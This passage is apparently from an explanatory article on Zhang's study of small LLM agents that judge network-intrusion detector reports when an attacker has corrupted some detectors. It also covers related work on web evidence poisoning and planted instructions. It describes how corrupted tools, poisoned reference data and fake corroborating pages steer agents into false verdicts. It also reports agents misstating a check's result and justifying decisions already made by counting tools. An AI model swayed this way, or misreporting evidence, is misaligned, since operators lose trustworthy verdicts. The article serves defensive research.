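The Qwen agent was about as accurate as majority vote, but it made different mistakes. Whenever majority vote was wrong, it adopted the false label. With one or two corrupted detectors, the agent usually abstained instead, so it adopted the false label on only 2 per cent of flows with one and 19 per cent with two. With three, it adopted the false label on 49 per cent.

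Abstaining is safer than a false verdict, but a person then has to review the flow. The agents also abstained when no detector was corrupted. On 300 flows where uncorrupted detectors disagreed, simple statistical rules were at least 99 per cent accurate, while the Llama agent abstained on 63 per cent. Uncorrupted detectors disagree on only 0.67 per cent of flows, but Zhang estimates that an agent like this would still send people about 2,400 easy cases a day.

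The agents' written reasons suggest that they mostly counted how many tools agreed. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, they mentioned conflict between the tools in 94 per cent of their reasons, even when three of the four agreed. When they adopted a false label, 95 per cent of their reasons included the number of tools that agreed, which an attacker can set by corrupting tools.

Zhang then corrupted one detector and varied only its reported confidence. The Qwen-7B agent abstained on 1 per cent of flows when the false report came with 50 per cent confidence, on 13 per cent at 99 per cent, and on 25 to 34 per cent at the detector's usual near-certainty. No agent adopted the lone false label on more than 9 per cent of flows. An attacker who controlled one detector would therefore have trouble making these agents give a false verdict, but could overload the analysts with flows the agents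 abstained on. The larger Qwen-14B abstained more often, on 29 to 48 per cent of flows.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the Llama agent's accuracy from 50 to 88 per cent when one detector was corrupted, but it made both agents adopt the false label more often when three were corrupted.

### A check on the raw measurements

Zhang's defence uses the 82 measurements, which the corrupted detectors can't alter. It works in four steps:

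1. Each detector gets one vote, whatever confidence it states. The isolation forest can't name an attack, so the program divides its "anomalous" vote among all five.
2. The program measures conflict. It finds the label that fits the most detectors' reports and subtracts that share of detectors from 1. If all four reports fit one label, the conflict is 0, and if at most two do, it is 0.5.
3. It compares the flow's measurements with those of known flows, up to 20,000 for each label, to see which known flows are most similar.
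4. If the conflict is no more than 0.25 and the comparison supports the winner of the vote, the program accepts that label. Otherwise it investigates further.

The comparison in step 3 produces a trust score for each label:

trust score = (distance to the nearest known flow with any other label) / (distance to the nearest known flow with this label)

Distance here means how much two flows differ across all the measurements, after the program puts the measurements on a common scale. A score above 1 means the flow is closer to known examples of this label than to those of any other label.

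In an invented example, a DDoS flow arrives while the random forest and the decision tree are corrupted. Both report "harmless", while XGBoost reports DDoS and the isolation forest reports "anomalous". Two reports fit "harmless" and two fit DDoS, so the conflict is 0.5 and the program investigates. The nearest known DDoS flow is at distance 0.4, the nearest DoS flow at 1.0 and the nearest harmless flow at 2.0, with flows of every other type farther away. The trust score is 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 for DDoS and 0.4/2.0 = 0.2 for "harmless".

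If XGBoost is corrupted too, three reports fit "harmless". The conflict drops to 0.25, so the detectors look more reliable even though more of them are corrupted. That conflict is too low to trigger an investigation by itself, but the program still investigates because the trust scores haven't changed and "harmless" still scores only 0.2.

### The fixed rule and the agent

Zhang tested two ways of labeling the flows that need investigation. The first is a fixed rule that picks whichever of the two leading labels has the higher trust score, if that score is above 1, and otherwise abstains. The second is an agent that decides after receiving the detectors' reports, estimates of their past accuracy, the conflict and the trust scores. The table also includes a simpler use of the same comparison, in which the label of the nearest known flow counts as a fifth vote alongside the detectors, weighted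 by their reliability.

| Corrupted detectors | Fixed rule | Qwen-7B with the check | Llama-8B with the check | Check as a fifth vote | Check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 91% | 90% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 83% | 87% | 84% | 53% | 100% |

The last column shows that the nearest known flow gave the right label every time, so an operator could have done without all four detectors in this test. The results show that agents do far better when they can check the detectors' reports against sound evidence. They can't show whether combining the reports with the evidence is better than using the evidence alone. To find that out, one has to look at what happens when the check makes mistakes.

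With two corrupted detectors, the rule beat the agents, which abstained on 5 to 8 per cent of flows that the rule got right. With three corrupted detectors, the Qwen agent's 4-point lead could be due to chance. Under sporadic corruption, its 8-point lead was statistically significant.

The rule never adopted a false label, so its losses with three corrupted detectors were abstentions. They probably occurred when the isolation forest was the only uncorrupted detector, because then no uncorrupted report named the attack and the true label might not be among the leading two. If each detector was the uncorrupted one equally often, this would happen on a quarter of attack flows, or 21 per cent of the test. A second label picked at random from the five attacks would be correct for a fifth of these flows, which leaves 17 per cent, the same as the rule's shortfall. Unlike the rule, an agent can name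 an attack that ranked low in the vote.

The defence also called the agent on only 0.7 per cent of flows when no detector was corrupted, compared with 54 per cent when one was corrupted and all flows when two or more were.

### How the agents misread the check

An earlier version of the defence gave the agents more information and worked less well. In 307 investigated flows, the agents adopted the false label although the trust score favoured the true one. In 88 per cent of these cases, they wrote that the check supported the false label. One agent wrote that the check supported "harmless" over DDoS when it supported DDoS. The simplified version reduced the number of such flows to 100, 94 of them from the Llama agent, but the agents still gave the same kind of reason.

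Perhaps a ratio of distances is hard for a small model to interpret. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which sensor readings are mostly numbers with no obvious meaning while users speak in ordinary language. Zhang rewrote the instructions to give the result in words, such as "supports DoS", and to make the agent repeat it before giving a verdict. The Qwen agent then got every flow right, and the Llama agent got 94 to 100 per cent right. Zhang calls this a hypothesis, because the failures that prompted the change came from the test data.

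But misreading can't be the whole explanation. In both cases where an agent still adopted a false label after the rewrite, it repeated the check's result correctly, then overruled it because two tools agreed with high confidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports the same inconsistency between checking and deciding in 12 models. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it adopted that answer 93 to 100 per cent of the time when they had to answer the question themselves. Changing a model's answer by intervening in its internal calculations sometimes changed its stated verdict to match. The agents' remarks about the trust score may therefore justify a decision they had already made by counting tools. If so, clearer wording would help less than a fixed rule that makes the decision depend on the check.

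The corruption distorted some of the extra information in the earlier version. That version weighted each detector by its reliability, which a standard statistical method estimated from how well the detector agreed with the others. When two detectors were persistently corrupted, the method rated both as almost perfectly reliable, much as dishonest cars can raise each other's trust scores. The program then investigated only 58 per cent of flows, and the true label was among the two leading candidates for only 60 per cent of those, so the check often could not confirm it. Dropping the weights raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77 to 100 per cent. In a pilot, Zhang also showed the agents a single probability, which looked like new evidence but was calculated from the same reports. With three detectors corrupted, the agents followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow.

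### When the check makes mistakes

Zhang then gave wrong labels to between 5 and 30 per cent of the known flows, which lowered the check's own accuracy to between 90 and 59 per cent.

With no more than one corrupted detector, the defence was about as accurate as the faulty check, because a mistake in the check could override all four detectors even when they were right. Using the check as a fifth vote worked better in these conditions. It kept accuracy at 98 per cent or more because the detectors could outvote the check.

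With two corrupted detectors, the order reversed, and agents using the check did better at every error rate. With three, they scored between 52 and 81 per cent, while the fifth vote scored between 7 and 27. An operator choosing between the two designs would need to know how many detectors are corrupted, which the system is meant to find out. The choice depends on which is more likely, a few mistakes in the reference data or an attacker who controls most of the tools.

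The fixed rule and the agents also failed differently when the check was wrong and most of the detectors were uncorrupted. The rule abstained on 87 to 92 per cent of these flows, because the check rarely supported either of the leading labels. The Qwen agent accepted the check's wrong result and got at most 4 per cent right. It had been told, correctly, that the check was independent of the tools, but this did not guarantee that the check was right.

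These errors were random. An attacker who could edit the reference data would do more damage by changing the labels of flows similar to a planned attack. Zhang describes the test as only a first step towards studying that kind of attack.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found a related problem in agents that analyse tables of data. Their program altered what a tool returned but left the table intact, so the right answer was still recoverable from it. When the program altered only the first result, repeating the task helped a good deal, even without an instruction to check anything. When it could also alter later results, agents made fresh checks and still adopted wrong answers.

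### When the attacker changes the traffic

Zhang's study doesn't cover attackers who make the attack itself look more like ordinary traffic. Such attackers would change the measurements that both the check and the detectors depend on. Zhang identifies three of the four detectors as sharing these measurements with the trust score.

In the invented example, suppose the disguised flow is now 1.5 from the nearest DDoS flow and 0.5 from the nearest harmless one, so the trust score for "harmless" is 3. Uncorrupted detectors may well label the flow harmless too, in which case the conflict is 0 and the program accepts the label without investigating. The detectors all depend on the same traffic, much as aircraft and ground stations both depend on GPS. Catching the mistake would take evidence that the attacker can't shape by changing the traffic. Records from the targeted computer might work, if the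 attacker hasn't taken it over.

A new kind of attack creates a different problem, because the program has no known examples to compare it with. The nearest label always gets a trust score of at least 1, however far away it is. If the nearest harmless flow is at distance 40 and the nearest known attack at 50, "harmless" scores 50/40, or 1.25. Zhang writes that, at best, the score supports no known label and the rule abstains, but unless the program also sets a maximum distance, it could accept the new attack as harmless.

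### Larger models

Zhang's agents ran on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024 and compressed to run on a laptop. Larger models may weigh the evidence differently, and several studies have tested them on parts of the problem.

AI agents can easily sort alarms when no detector is corrupted. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 recognised false alarms almost perfectly, including some from the same 2017 dataset.

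Recognising dependent reports is harder, and models vary in how well they do it. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted dependent reports almost exactly right, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three exact copies as worth about 2.9 independent reports. These models were told how the reports depended on each other, whereas an agent facing four detectors would not be told that three of them shared a fault.

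Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models two conflicting reports from sources with different track records. The larger models nearly always identified the more reliable source. The researchers then swapped the track records and measured, in percentage points, how far the models' choices moved. They also measured the effect of making the supporting evidence independent, in the same unit.

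| Model | Swapping the track records | Making the evidence independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 |

Neither habit would be safe with corrupted detectors. A detector that an attacker has just taken over still has an excellent track record, so GPT-6 Sol might trust it. GPT-5.4 might trust three corrupted detectors because their different designs make them look independent. When a trusted record settled the question, however, all four models chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. They might therefore use a nearest-neighbour check better than Zhang's agents did, at least if the prompt states the result plainly.

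On the web, an attacker can supply both the claim and what looks like confirmation. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for product recommendations after planting pages about brands that don't exist. They made the pages more convincing while keeping the number of pages the same. The table shows how often agents that had seen a fake brand recommended it, with and without a warning in the prompt.

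| Agent | Bare claim | Claim within a plausible review or ranking | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, warned | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, warned | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |

Across all ten agents, the warning increased how often they looked up the brand and read a new, honest page, from about 2 to 17 per cent of runs. Warned agents checked equally often for all three kinds of page, but their recommendation rate rose from 28.6 per cent with bare claims to 38.6 per cent with apparent corroboration. The checks therefore seem to have changed fewer decisions when claims appeared corroborated, though very few runs show an agent accepting a fake brand and then checking it.

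Using a bigger model doesn't fix a majority vote either. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) had five copies of Llama-3.3-70B vote on reasoning problems. With three of them corrupted, accuracy fell to 0.8 per cent on one test and 11.1 per cent on another. Interleaving the agents' work before the vote raised accuracy to 89.1 and 68.5 per cent. Honest agents can work through a reasoning problem themselves, which probably explains much of the recovery. Zhang's agents couldn't work out what a flow was from the reports alone.

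### Rules that count who controls the sources

Fixed rules can beat larger models too. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) describes a test in which systems answered questions about a simulated person's month from five records, including plans, self-reports and device logs. The records were wrong in predictable directions. For example, people plan more exercise than they do. A rule that had learned each record's typical errors answered 80.3 per cent of questions correctly, against 70.0 per cent for the best prompted model and about 69 per cent for majority vote. When GPT-5.4 received the same extracted facts as the rule, it scored 71.4 per cent.

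The comparison gives the rule an advantage because the rule had learned from labelled examples that the models never saw. The comparison also included no attacker. A rule that learns how a source usually errs could fail badly when someone takes over that source, as Zhang's reliability weights did.

In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for when an agent may take an action such as paying an invoice. The rule counts the parties an attacker would have to corrupt, not the reports that agree. For example, if GitHub hosts two records of where a software package came from, they count as one source, because one break-in could falsify both. The operator chooses how many corrupted parties the rule must withstand. The agent may act only if exactly one action is consistent with the evidence under that limit. Otherwise it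 abstains and a person decides. Pandey, Jain and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee against wrong actions can abstain less often.

A planted instruction to extract a false value fooled four of the five current models tested. The rule approved no unsafe payment, but it needs independent sources, which are scarce. Only about 15 per cent of 70,966 entries on sanctions lists had three or more separate issuers, and none of 450 software packages had three separate sources for its origin.

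The four detectors in Zhang's system are different programs, but they learned from the same collection of flows that supplies the check's known examples. In the test with wrong labels, Zhang changed only the check's copy of the collection, not the detectors. Someone who altered the collection before anyone trained the detectors might corrupt all four and the check together. Under the rule of Pandey and colleagues, the five would then count as one source.
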